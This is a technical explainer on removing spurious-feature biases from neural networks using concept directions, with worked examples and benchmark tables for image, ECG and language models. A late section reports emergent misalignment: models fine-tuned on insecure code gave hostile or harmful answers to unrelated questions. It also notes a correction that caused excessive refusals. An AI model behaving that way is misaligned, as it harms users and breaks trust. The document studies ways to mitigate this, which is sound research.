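A convincing heatmap can also come from a misaligned direction. To see what a direction responds to, Dreyer and colleagues multiplied it entry by entry with an image's activations and traced the result back to the pixels with LRP. For the timestamp, the hidden message and the brightness, the heatmaps of SVM and ridge directions highlighted the feature about as well as those of the covariance direction, although their alignment was much worse. The SVM and ridge heatmaps visibly included irrelevant background only for shirt collars in celebrity portraits. The example with two activations suggests why misalignment can be hard to detect this way. The direction (−1, 1) includes the activation that responds to the feature,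 so the heatmap highlights the feature, and the effect of the unwanted first entry may be hard to see. Heatmaps are therefore useful for rejecting directions that highlight the wrong region, but not for confirming that a direction is well aligned.

A direction is also unreliable if it changes noticeably when the developer recomputes it with other negative examples. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a TCAV score could be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would change the conclusion from a positive influence to none. A stable direction can still be wrong, for example when a tint accompanies every band-aid.

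The most direct check is to insert the feature into images and measure the change in activations, as in the alignment experiments. Inserting a band-aid means cutting it out of one photograph and pasting it into others, which requires a mask. *Navigating Neural Space* used automatically generated masks for this and describes the results as error-prone. A short program can add a brightness shift or a hidden message to any image, so the check is easiest for some of the biases that masks can't correct.

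In those cases the average change could serve as the concept direction, without any concept labels, if the inserted feature closely matched the real one. A program that brightens every pixel by the same rule may not reproduce a particular scanner's effect on an X-ray, and labelled images from that scanner would then give a better direction.

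## Correcting a model along a concept direction

A developer who has a concept direction for band-aids can use it in three corrections without further annotation. Two are part of the original Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), and the third is Dreyer and colleagues' penalty on the latent gradient.

In the formulas below, a is the list of latent activations for one image and v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product v·a measures how far the activations lie along that direction.

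### Three corrections from the same labels

*Projective ClArC* (P-ClArC) works while the network makes predictions and needs no training. Before the activations reach the head, it replaces them with

a′ = a − (v·(a − z₋)) v

where z₋ is the average activation of the labelled images without band-aids. Every image then has the same value along v, the one typical of an image without a band-aid. Its activations perpendicular to v don't change. If the head is a single linear layer with weights w and constant term b, the developer can build the correction into it. As Anders and colleagues show, the new weights are w − (w·v)v and the new constant is b + (w·v)(v·z₋).

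*Augmentative ClArC* (A-ClArC) uses the same formula during fine-tuning, but with z₊, the average activation of the images that contain band-aids. The head then receives activations that indicate a band-aid for every training image, including the malignant ones, so the band-aid no longer helps to separate the classes. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the extra step. Anders and colleagues argue that adding a feature is often easier to model than removing it. For example, an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it.

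*Right Reason ClArC* (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

L_RR = (∇ₐ head(a) · v)²

Fine-tuning reduces this penalty until a small step along v hardly changes the output.

RR-ClArC requires the developer to freeze every layer up to and including the one in which v lies. The direction v describes how those layers encode band-aids. If fine-tuning changed the layers, they could start to encode band-aids along another direction, and the penalty would still apply to v. The same argument holds for A-ClArC, but not for P-ClArC, which changes no weights in these layers. With the layers frozen, the network can only learn to weigh its existing features differently, not to extract new ones. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a developer could afterwards unfreeze all layers and fine-tune on clean data.

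### An example with two weights

Suppose a₁ rises with regular lesion borders, which are valid evidence for a benign lesion, and a₂ rises with band-aids. The head computes a benign score of a₁ + 2a₂, so its weights are w = (1, 2). The band-aid direction is v = (0, 1), and a₂ averages 0 in images without band-aids and 1 in images with them. A lesion with an irregular border and a band-aid has the activations (0, 1), so its score of 2 comes entirely from the band-aid.

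P-ClArC sets a₂ to 0, which lowers the score to 0. RR-ClArC penalizes the latent gradient along v. For a linear head, this gradient is the weight vector w, so the penalty is (w·v)² = 4. Setting the second weight to 0 removes the penalty and leaves a corrected head with weights (1, 0), under which the image also scores 0.

A-ClArC works less directly, by setting a₂ to 1 in every training image, which adds 2 to every score. The head can cancel this by lowering either the weight on a₂ or its constant term, with the same training error. Plain gradient descent changes both by equal amounts, because the constant term behaves like a weight on an input that is always 1. If all scores have to fall by 2, the weight on a₂ therefore ends at 1 instead of 0. This fits Dreyer and colleagues' observation that A-ClArC may remove a bias only partially. Anders and colleagues avoid the problem in their illustration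 by adding the feature to only some images of the other class. The feature then varies within both classes without predicting either, so relying on it causes errors.

Suppose the developer wrongly estimates the direction as v = (−1, 1)/√2, which a linear classifier can produce when two activations share noise. The penalty starts at 0.5 instead of 4, so the network looks much less biased than it is. The penalty is zero when the two weights are equal, and the nearest such point to (1, 2) is (1.5, 1.5). With these weights, the head still adds 1.5 to the score for a band-aid. P-ClArC along the same direction gives the same weights, since (1, 2) − 0.5·(−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5).

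A stronger penalty can't fix this, because the penalty is already zero. When Dreyer and colleagues tested RR-ClArC on VGG-16 with different kinds of direction, the covariance directions gave the highest accuracy on biased test images for every planted feature. Increasing the penalty's weight helped up to a point, but beyond that overall accuracy fell. They expect a strong penalty to be harmful when the direction is imperfect or when the bias shares its direction with useful features.

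### Collateral damage

Even a perfectly estimated direction can cause that second kind of harm. Suppose a valid colour pattern raises both activations, along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out the bias direction, (0, 1), leaves (0.6, 0), which is 60% of the pattern's length. In general, the fraction of a valid feature's length that remains is √(1 − c²), where c is its cosine similarity to the bias direction. If c were 0.2 instead of 0.8, 98% would remain, so a slight overlap removes little of the valid feature.

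The colour pattern's contribution to the prediction can shrink by more than its length does. With the weights (1, 2), the pattern added 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 to the score before the projection. Afterwards it adds 0.6, or 27% as much. P-ClArC alone can't compensate for this, but fine-tuning could, by raising the weight on a₁ to about 3.7. That would also amplify everything else that a₁ responds to.

P-ClArC is harmless only if the network encodes all other concepts perpendicular to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. It implies that clean images all have about the same value along v. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) checked this in two ResNet-18 networks in *Reactive Model Correction* and found considerable variation. In one network, which classified skin lesions, v represented reflections of a bright lamp. Clean photographs with pale skin or white patches also scored high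 along v, and these features may matter for the diagnosis.

The other network sorted computer-generated birds into two classes. The researchers had put a green box into a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled those images as class 1, so that the network would predict class 1 whenever the box was present. The direction for the box overlapped with the ordinary features of class 1, so projecting it out also removed the network's ability to recognise class 1. Accuracy on clean images fell from 98.8% to 40.1%, and the reported F1 score of 28.6% is exactly what a classifier would get by assigning all of these images to class 0.

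The damage can grow with the number of biases. In a version with ten classes, Bareeva and colleagues added up to ten different background objects to images of one class and then projected out all ten directions. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 3.6% for ResNet-18 and from 91.8% to 4.6% for VGG-16.

### How a correlation puts task evidence into the direction

A direction can also contain task evidence because of how the developer computed it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) analysed this problem in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, which Bareeva and colleagues cite as a reason to correct more selectively. Kumar and colleagues mainly criticise iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats both steps until no linear classifier can predict the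 concept.

Kumar and colleagues assume conditions that should favour the method. Task and concept have separate activations, and the concept's activations are enough to predict the concept label perfectly. They prove that a classifier that maximises its margin, such as an SVM, will still use the task activations if these also predict the concept label for the images nearest the boundary. Four invented images show why:

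| Class | Concept present? | Task activation | Concept activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | No | −1 | −1 |
| B | Yes | −1 | 3 |
| A | No | 1 | −3 |

The concept activation alone separates the images with the concept from those without it, and the nearest images are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The direction (1, 1)/√2 also separates them, with every image at a distance of about 1.41. The SVM selects this direction because its margin is larger, although it gives task evidence as much weight as the concept.

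Projecting out this direction turns a task activation m and a concept activation p into (m − p)/2 and (p − m)/2. A head that used only the task activation now depends on the concept as well, so the correction has biased a network that was unbiased. The top two images in the table both end up at (0, 0), so no head can tell their classes apart. A second round would remove the one remaining direction and leave nothing. Networks with hundreds of activations retain information through more rounds, but Kumar and colleagues prove that enough rounds can erase all of it.

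The example also supports the advice to take both sets of images from one class. The two images in each class differ by (0, 4), so the covariance method applied within a class finds the correct direction, (0, 1). P-ClArC also projects only once per bias, so it avoids the gradual collapse. But Kumar and colleagues expect similar failures in any method that relies on a classifier trained to detect the concept, which would include ClArC with an SVM direction.

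One test of INLP used text classifiers that had never learned to use the concept INLP was meant to remove, because all their training examples had the same value of it. A sound correction should leave such a classifier unchanged. On an artificial task, where the classifier had to find number words and the concept was sentence length, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing. It fell sooner when the correlation between concept and label was stronger. On MultiNLI, where the task was to recognise contradictions between sentences and the concept was the presence of words such as "never", accuracy fell to the level of guessing at every strength of correlation except zero.

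Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In the artificial task, when the concept and label agreed in 80% of the examples, accuracy began to drop after a few rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the correction. A developer can run the same check on any correction in this section by applying the correction to a network known not to rely on the feature.

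### Removing the concept but keeping the task

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes several later methods that try to remove a concept with less damage. RLACE trains a single projection after which a linear classifier can't predict the concept. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, also prevents a linear classifier from predicting the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. Even a small change can still damage evidence the model needs for its task, and earlier methods that kept more of this evidence left the concept partly predictable. The 2025 paper looks for a way to preserve the evidence without leaving the concept linearly predictable.

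A correction can remove one direction and leave the other unchanged as long as the two directions differ. In the example of collateral damage, replacing (a₁, a₂) with (a₁, 4a₁/3) sends the band-aid direction (0, 1) to zero and leaves the colour pattern (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. The replacement discards a₂ and rebuilds the pattern's second component from its first. If the pattern lay along (0.1, 0.995), the factor would be about 10 instead of 4/3, and it would also multiply any noise in a₁.

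Such a projection also requires the direction of the task evidence. The class labels could supply one, but in a biased dataset that direction also includes the bias. For example, the difference between the average benign and malignant images includes band-aids.

### Correcting only the affected class

A feature can be misleading for one class and valid for another. P-ClArC and A-ClArC can't make this distinction, because they change activations that the scores of all classes depend on. RR-ClArC can apply its penalty to a weighted sum of the class scores:

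L_RR = (∇ₐ [m · head(a)] · v)²

To correct one class, the developer sets its entry in m to 1 and all others to 0. To correct every class, Dreyer and colleagues choose each entry at random from −1 and 1 for every image. The average penalty is then the sum of the squared sensitivities. If a step along v raised one score by 2 and lowered another by 2, the average penalty would be 8. If all entries were set to 1, the two changes would cancel and the penalty would be zero.

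The researchers tested correcting a single class on ImageNet, after stamping a time and date onto half of the photographs of tench, a freshwater fish. Digits are useful for recognising a digital clock but not a fish. The researchers measured accuracy before and after each correction on clean images of the classes whose scores rose strongly when they added a timestamp. Accuracy dropped significantly with P-ClArC and A-ClArC, but the network kept its accuracy with RR-ClArC applied only to "tench".

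The input-gradient penalty, also applied only to "tench", did not harm these classes either. When RR-ClArC targeted all classes, it did about as much harm as P-ClArC and A-ClArC. The other classes were therefore spared because the correction targeted only "tench", not because it used the latent gradient.

This remedy needs no additional labels, only knowledge of which class is affected. It doesn't help when that class has a valid feature that overlaps with the bias. The penalty also doesn't account for the timestamp's effect on competing classes. If the timestamp lowers the score for every other fish, the model is still more likely to predict "tench".

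### Correcting only images that show the feature

Bareeva and colleagues' *reactive* correction applies P-ClArC only to images that meet a chosen condition. The network first makes an ordinary prediction. If the condition holds, the activations go through the projection and the head runs again. The condition can be, for example, that the network has predicted a class linked to the bias, that a detector finds the feature in the image, or a combination of the two.

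The class condition requires a list of which biases go with which classes. The detector needs yes/no labels, which can be the same ones used for the concept direction. Bareeva and colleagues also suggest finer conditions, such as evidence that the feature influenced the particular prediction, or an expert's judgement of the heatmap.

They tested the method on skin photographs with three naturally occurring biases: band-aids, skin markers and reflections. The table shows accuracy in per cent, before the slash for photographs without these features and after it for a test set in which they added a reflection to every photograph.

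| Correction | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| P-ClArC on every image | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Only for linked classes | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Only when detected | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Only when both hold | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Reactive correction prevented most of the damage to clean photographs but was less reliable at removing the bias. With the detector, accuracy on photographs with reflections barely improved for EfficientNet-B0 and fell for ResNet-18. For VGG-16, it reached about half of what P-ClArC achieved when applied to every image. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to conditions that fail to trigger when they should. The simpler class condition did better than the detector on photographs with reflections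 in all three networks.

With the detector, ResNet-18 scored 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with the green box, but these results are less impressive than they look. P-ClArC had made this network assign almost every image to class 0, and the reported scores imply that all test images with the box belonged to class 0. A rule that assigns class 0 whenever a green box is detected would have done equally well without using any information about the bird.

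As that case also shows, reactive correction spares the images that don't trigger it but can still remove valid features from those that do. If a patient's lesion has a band-aid beside it, for example, the prediction comes from the network that has lost those features.

### Networks with better separated concepts

A more thorough remedy would be a network that encodes the bias and the task evidence in perpendicular directions, so that projecting out the bias removes nothing else. The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. Bareeva and colleagues show that ordinary networks don't separate concepts this way. The directions overlapped even when computed from pairs of images that differed only in the inserted feature, so poor labelling is an unlikely cause. They note that the pairs weren't perfect, because a green box sometimes hides the bird's beak.

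Separation wouldn't be enough by itself either. Kumar and colleagues prove that even in a perfectly separated network, the classifier's direction still mixes concept and task. A developer would need both well-separated concepts and a well-estimated direction.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide this separation after training, but someone has to inspect their directions to find the one that represents the bias. The comparisons relevant to using them for correction come from language models.

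### Removing directions while a language model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can also change its behavior outside that task. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The training data contains no such answers, but its examples are as consistent with a malicious attitude as with the narrow skill.

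Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, leave the training data unchanged and intervene in the model's latent activations. Their method, CAFT, projects out directions that represent the unwanted concept throughout fine-tuning. The model has to learn the task without the concept, so it comes to rely on something else. P-ClArC applies a similar projection to a model that has already been trained.

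They report a tenfold reduction in misaligned responses without a loss of performance on the training distribution. In a forum post of the same title, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) add that the method can work even when a misleading cue appears in every fine-tuning example. A-ClArC would have little effect in that case, because the cue already fails to distinguish the examples. An earlier workshop paper, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), reports more mixed results. The method completely removed a gender-related spurious correlation, but when the model had to answer one of two multiple-choice questions and ignore the other, it succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios.

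With CAFT, someone still has to identify the directions to remove. If every fine-tuning example contains the cue, they can't compare fine-tuning examples with and without it, so they have to use other texts for the comparison or inspect candidate directions.

### Finding the direction in the weight update

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that finds the direction without concept labels. It works with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices W and learns a small correction ΔW for each. The procedure has three stages:

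1. Fine-tune the model normally and record each ΔW.
2. Compute the strongest component of each ΔW by singular value decomposition. It consists of an input direction v, to which the layer has become more responsive, and an output direction u, in which it responds.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At every training step, remove this component from the gradient g of each matrix: g ← g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ.

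The strongest component should represent the bias because the bias pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a varied task pushes them in many different ways. Suppose each of 100 examples pushes by 1 along the bias direction and by 1 along one of ten perpendicular task directions, with ten examples for each task direction. The pushes add up to 100 for the bias and 10 for each task direction. If the task had only one direction, its total would also be 100, and the method couldn't distinguish it from the bias. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the method identifies the bias when the task is varied enough and the bias is unlikely under the original model, which makes its pushes large.

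Unlike a projection, GRASP also leaves the concept in the activations, so the model can still use the concept wherever the original model did. GRASP only prevents fine-tuning from adding new reliance along this component, so it can't correct a bias that the original model already has.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure code. The first column shows the share of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned. The second shows the share of code completions that contained a vulnerability, the intended result of the fine-tuning.

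| Method | Source of the direction | Misaligned answers (%) | Task performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT | Principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT | Sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, 2 epochs | Labelled answers | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | Weight update | 0.0 | 92.3 |

In these figures, CAFT reduces task performance somewhat. The sparse autoencoder preserved slightly more performance than the principal components did but left far more misalignment, so its supposedly cleaner concepts brought no clear advantage. The labelled direction came from the average difference between aligned and misaligned answers. It reduced misalignment to 0.6% after one epoch, but misalignment returned with further training, apparently because the model came to encode it in other directions.

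A second experiment compared GRASP with projecting out the directions only at prediction time, using a smaller model fine-tuned on subtly wrong medical advice. Without either method, 2.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. GRASP reduced this to 0.5%. Projection reduced it to 0.3%, but the model then refused to answer 65 of 800 general questions and properly engaged with only 33% of the medical ones. P-ClArC causes similar collateral damage in image classifiers.

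GRASP was only partly successful with naturally occurring text. Fine-tuning on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, the probability rose to 0.397.

The researchers chose three datasets where their assumptions plausibly held, including the assumption that every example pushes the model towards the bias to some degree. Band-aids appear in only some of the skin photographs, so the proof doesn't directly cover that case. GRASP also requires human judgement, because the strongest component of an update could be a legitimate part of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise developers to inspect that component and decide whether it represents a spurious correlation worth removing.

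## Testing the correction, and how the two routes compare

After a successful correction, the network predicts the same class with or without the misleading feature and still recognises the task evidence. Studies of masks and concept directions usually report clean accuracy, biased accuracy, the share of a heatmap that falls on the feature, and the TCAV score. A network can do well on any one of these measures and still be unfit for use.

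### Accuracy with and without the feature

If a program can insert the feature, a developer measures biased accuracy by adding it to every test image. This wasn't possible for shirt collars, which already appeared in the celebrity portraits, so Dreyer and colleagues used only the test portraits that showed a collar. The resulting accuracies are less precise, with standard errors of up to 3.3 percentage points.

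A small gap between clean and biased accuracy does not by itself show that a correction worked. In the same study, an EfficientNet-B0 correctly classified 84.2% of clean skin photographs but only 62.9% of those with a hidden message. After P-ClArC, which projects the concept direction out of the activations, the figures were 19.7% and 29.6%. The network no longer did worse on photographs with the message, but it had lost most of its ability to classify lesions.

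When a correction raises one accuracy and lowers the other, the better network depends on how common the feature will be in use. If a share q of the images contains it, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · biased accuracy

With the latent-gradient penalty (RR-ClArC), the same EfficientNet-B0 reached 78.7% on clean photographs, 5.5 points below the uncorrected network, and 75.6% on those with the message, 12.7 points above it. It therefore does better overall only if q, the share of photographs with the message, is above 5.5/18.2, or about 30%. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, although a missed melanoma is worse than a false alarm.

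An average over many classes can also hide the bias. Pahde and colleagues trained a network to recognise 23 conditions in ECGs, with an artificial signal in half the recordings of one condition, an enlarged left ventricle. Adding the signal to every test recording lowered accuracy only from 96% to 94%, but the network wrongly reported an enlarged ventricle in 43% of the recordings without one, up from almost none. If accuracy is the average over 23 yes/no answers, a 43% error rate on one of them lowers the average by only about 43/23 = 1.9 points. It is therefore useful to check the false positive rate of the affected class as well.

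### The share of relevance on the feature

If Rᵢ is the relevance of pixel i in a heatmap and Mᵢ is the mask's entry for that pixel, the relevance share is

R_bias = Σᵢ |Rᵢ Mᵢ| / Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

For example, if four pixels have the relevances 3, −1, 4 and 2 and the mask covers the first two, the share is 4/10. For a brightened X-ray, the mask covers every pixel, so the share is always 1, however well the correction has worked. This measure is therefore useless for non-local biases, and Dreyer and colleagues report it only for timestamps and collars.

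Even for a localised bias, less relevance on the feature doesn't guarantee better predictions. In VGG-16, the mask penalty on the input gradient reduced the timestamp's share of relevance from 19.6% to 6.8%, and RR-ClArC reduced it to 8.7%. But biased accuracy was 62.6% with RR-ClArC, compared with 49.6% with the mask penalty. The mask penalty has an advantage on the relevance measure because it acts directly on the pixels used to calculate it.

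The share can also rise while the network improves. When Pahde and colleagues applied the mask penalty to the ECG network, false positives fell from 43% to 32%, but the share of relevance on the affected second rose from 48% to 57%.

### The TCAV score and the size of the effect

TCAV also works for features without a location. For a set X_bias of images that contain the feature, it is the share for which a small step along the concept direction h would raise the output:

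TCAV = |{x in X_bias : ∇ₐ head(a(x)) · h > 0}| / |X_bias|

A score near 1 means the feature almost always counts in favour of the class, and a score near 0 means it almost always counts against the class. The ideal score is 0.5, where the feature's effect has no consistent sign. Pahde and colleagues report the distance from 0.5, |TCAV − 0.5|.

The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. It is 1 if four images have sensitivities of 0.01 each, although the feature hardly matters, and 0.5 if the sensitivities are 5, 5, −5 and −5, although the feature strongly affects every prediction. Averaging the absolute sensitivities avoids this problem. For the hidden message in ResNet-18, RR-ClArC reduced this average by almost 99%, from 8.19 to 0.11. TCAV fell only from 1.00 to 0.76, which alone would suggest that much of the bias remained.

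Neither version is an independent test of RR-ClArC, because both measure sensitivity along the direction that the penalty suppressed. In vision transformers, Pahde and colleagues reduced the average sensitivity to a black microscope surround from 1.47 to 0.00, yet biased accuracy rose only from 27% to 31%. The surround must still have been affecting the predictions, probably through activations outside the estimated direction. Biased accuracy doesn't depend on that direction, so it can reveal this failure.

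### Four biases in three networks

Dreyer and colleagues compared the two routes on three planted features and one that occurred naturally:

| Feature | Images and task | How often the feature occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 12,611 hand X-rays, five age groups | In 20% of the X-rays from one age group |
| Hidden message | 25,331 skin photographs, eight diagnoses | In 8% of the melanomas (12.5% for ResNet-18) |
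| Timestamp | 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | In 50% of the photographs of tench |
| Shirt collar | About 33,500 celebrity portraits, blond or not | Naturally, in 6% of the blond portraits |

The researchers chose these rates so that the networks would learn the planted features. They also stamped 0.1% of the photographs from all ImageNet classes and relabelled them as tench. The hidden message replaced the last three binary digits of each colour value, or the last two for EfficientNet-B0, so it changed a value by at most 7 out of 255.

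The uncorrected networks received as many epochs of fine-tuning as the corrected ones, so the differences aren't due to extra training. All the latent-space methods used covariance directions. The table shows biased accuracy in per cent for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order.

| Feature | Uncorrected | Mask penalty | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8 / 46.3 / 44.3 | 49.8 / 47.9 / 49.6 | 77.4 / 70.7 / 35.1 | 69.0 / 57.4 / 54.2 | 77.7 / 74.2 / 70.3 |
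| Hidden message | 34.9 / 56.8 / 62.9 | 42.8 / 61.1 / 68.7 | 49.0 / 59.9 / 29.6 | 49.5 / 65.0 / 72.8 | 57.0 / 71.2 / 75.6 |
| Timestamp | 43.5 / 52.9 / 53.2 | 49.6 / 59.1 / 59.1 | 62.6 / 61.7 / 54.6 | 60.9 / 63.3 / 69.9 | 62.6 / 64.0 / 70.8 |
| Shirt collar | 82.8 / 58.3 / 58.3 | 91.2 / 74.7 / 75.6 | 60.8 / 64.4 / 55.0 | 90.4 / 62.9 / 60.6 | 92.6 / 75.3 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest biased accuracy in every case, tying once with P-ClArC. Its advantage over the mask penalty was largest for brightness. Averaged over the three networks, RR-ClArC raised accuracy on brightened X-rays by 27 points, while the mask penalty raised it by 2.

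Dreyer and colleagues conclude that masks are effective only for localised biases. The averages for the other features support this less clearly. The mask penalty raised accuracy by 14 points on collars but by only 6 on timestamps, the same as on hidden messages, which have no location. Timestamps had reduced the networks' accuracy less than hidden messages had, so those 6 points recovered a larger share of the lost accuracy. Still, the mask penalty left most of the timestamp bias in place, even though the researchers knew exactly which pixels to mask.

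### How the masks affected the comparison

The masks for brightness and the hidden message covered the whole image, so the poor result for brightness was predictable. The improvement on hidden messages is more surprising. It may have occurred because a full mask makes the network less sensitive to small changes in any pixel, and the message consists entirely of small changes. Brightening an X-ray changes most pixel values by much more.

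The brightness result in VGG-16 also depends on how the researchers set the penalty's strength. They tried a wide range of values and kept the one that did best on the validation images, which was 0.05 for brightness and 500,000 for collars. At 0.05, the mask penalty probably had almost no effect, which would explain why clean and biased accuracy both match the uncorrected network's to the first decimal place.

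Dreyer and colleagues made the collar masks automatically, by computing a heatmap for the collar direction in each portrait and keeping the pixels above a threshold. The mask penalty therefore relied on concept labels too, and its result doesn't show how well hand-drawn masks would have worked.

On collars, the results don't clearly favor either route. RR-ClArC scored 1.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points higher than the mask penalty in the three networks, but each difference is smaller than the standard error of either score. In EfficientNet-B0, RR-ClArC also lowered clean accuracy from 96.6% to 92.0%, while the mask penalty lowered it only to 95.4%. By the formula above, RR-ClArC would be the better choice for that network only if more than about 63% of the portraits showed a collar.

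The standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because they don't seem to include variation between training runs. The X-ray test set has about 1,261 images, and at an accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone would give a standard error of 1.4 points, exactly what the study reports. Leaving out variation between runs matters little for a difference of 28 points but could matter for a difference of 2.

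P-ClArC was unreliable. It lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 56.6% on the portraits in VGG-16 and from 81.8% to 60.8% on the skin photographs in ResNet-18, in addition to the collapse in EfficientNet-B0. But for brightness in VGG-16, it was almost as good as RR-ClArC and didn't harm clean accuracy.

Dreyer and colleagues tested their own method, RR-ClArC, though they also tuned the strength of the mask penalty. They say RR-ClArC doesn't significantly reduce clean accuracy. This is true of most of their results, but EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on skin photographs, which is well outside the standard errors.

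### Medical images and heart recordings

Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with larger networks. Besides the brightened chest X-rays, they used melanoma photographs, 20% of which had the microscope surround, and images of a diseased digestive tract, 10% of which had a timestamp. The mask penalty used exact masks. The table gives biased accuracy in per cent for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B-16), in that order.

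| Feature | Uncorrected | Mask penalty | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope surround | 25 / 28 / 27 | 73 / 51 / 59 | 58 / 59 / 30 | 64 / 76 / 31 |
| Timestamp | 67 / 62 / 42 | 96 / 82 / 54 | 88 / 92 / 43 | 95 / 96 / 42 |
| Brightness | 53 / 44 / 25 | Not tested | 78 / 76 / 32 | 82 / 79 / 31 |

There is no mask result for brightness because the researchers considered the feature impossible to localise in the image. The table therefore shows that a concept direction can correct this bias in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but not how much worse a mask would have done.

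For the two localised features, the better route depends on the network. Masks did better in VGG-16, although only by a point on timestamps, and RR-ClArC was clearly better in ResNet-50. In the transformer, masks more than doubled accuracy on photographs with the surround but lowered it by 4 points on clean ones, while RR-ClArC hardly helped with any of the three features. RR-ClArC's consistent lead in the 2023 study therefore doesn't hold for all architectures. Pahde was also one of that study's two main authors, so a preference for RR-ClArC is unlikely to explain the results that favour masks.

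It is unclear why RR-ClArC failed in the transformer. The researchers used the penalty strength that performed best on the validation set, which was 10 or 50, compared with at least a billion for the image networks without attention. The penalty still removed all measurable sensitivity along the concept direction, so a stronger penalty would not obviously have helped. P-ClArC also had little effect with the same direction, which suggests that the problem was the direction itself rather than how RR-ClArC used it.

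Pahde and colleagues tested masks that a program had derived from heatmaps of the concept direction. In VGG-16, these automatic masks gave a biased accuracy of 73% for the surround and 95% for the timestamp, almost the same as exact masks. In ResNet-50, they gave 43% and 76%, compared with 51% and 82% for exact masks.

P-ClArC again lowered VGG-16's clean accuracy, from 85% to 42% on skin photographs and from 97% to 78% on images of the digestive tract. The reactive version, which corrects only some images, kept clean accuracy at 84% and 97% and did about as well as P-ClArC on the biased images.

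In the ECGs, the bias is easy to mask, but the concept route works better. On recordings with the artificial signal, the false positive rate for an enlarged ventricle was 43% without a correction, 32% with masks, 9% with RR-ClArC and 2% with P-ClArC. Clean accuracy stayed at 96% throughout. TCAV would have given the wrong ranking here, because its distance from 0.5 was 0.06 for the uncorrected network and rose to 0.09 with RR-ClArC and 0.10 with P-ClArC.

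### Training time

The mask penalty requires the gradient of the output back to the pixels, whereas RR-ClArC requires it only back to the layer that contains the concept direction. Dreyer and colleagues measured the time per epoch for each method on the same graphics card. The table gives these times as multiples of the time for ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over the four datasets, with the highest value in brackets.

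| Network | Mask penalty | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.7 (2.0) | 1.2 (1.7) |
| ResNet-18 | 1.2 (1.5) | 1.1 (1.3) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.6 (13.2) | 1.2 (1.5) |

The mask penalty was slowest on the skin photographs, where an epoch took 1,383 seconds, compared with 105 for RR-ClArC. At that rate, ten epochs would take about 3.8 hours with masks and 18 minutes with RR-ClArC. A developer who had to try ten penalty strengths, for ten epochs each, would need about 38 hours with masks and 3 hours with RR-ClArC.

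A-ClArC took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning. None of these times includes the annotation or the calculation of a concept direction.

### When correcting one bias exposes another

Most of these experiments test a network only on the feature that the correction targeted. But correcting for one misleading feature can make the network worse on images with a different one. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) describes this problem and introduces UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures with two misleading features, the background and an object near the car.

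*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how this can happen in a simple linear model. Every feature pushes the prediction towards one class, with a strength that depends on how reliably the feature predicted the label in training. For example, a feature that agreed with the label in 95% of the training images has a strength of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The model is right if the pushes towards the correct class outweigh the others.

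Suppose a photograph shows a malignant lesion with both a band-aid and a ruler. In the training data, band-aids occur mostly beside benign lesions and rulers beside malignant ones. If the lesion adds 2 to the score for "malignant", the ruler adds 2 and the band-aid subtracts 3, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the network correctly predicts "malignant". If a developer removes only the reliance on rulers, the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the network wrongly predicts "benign". Correcting both biases gives a total of 2, so the prediction is correct again.

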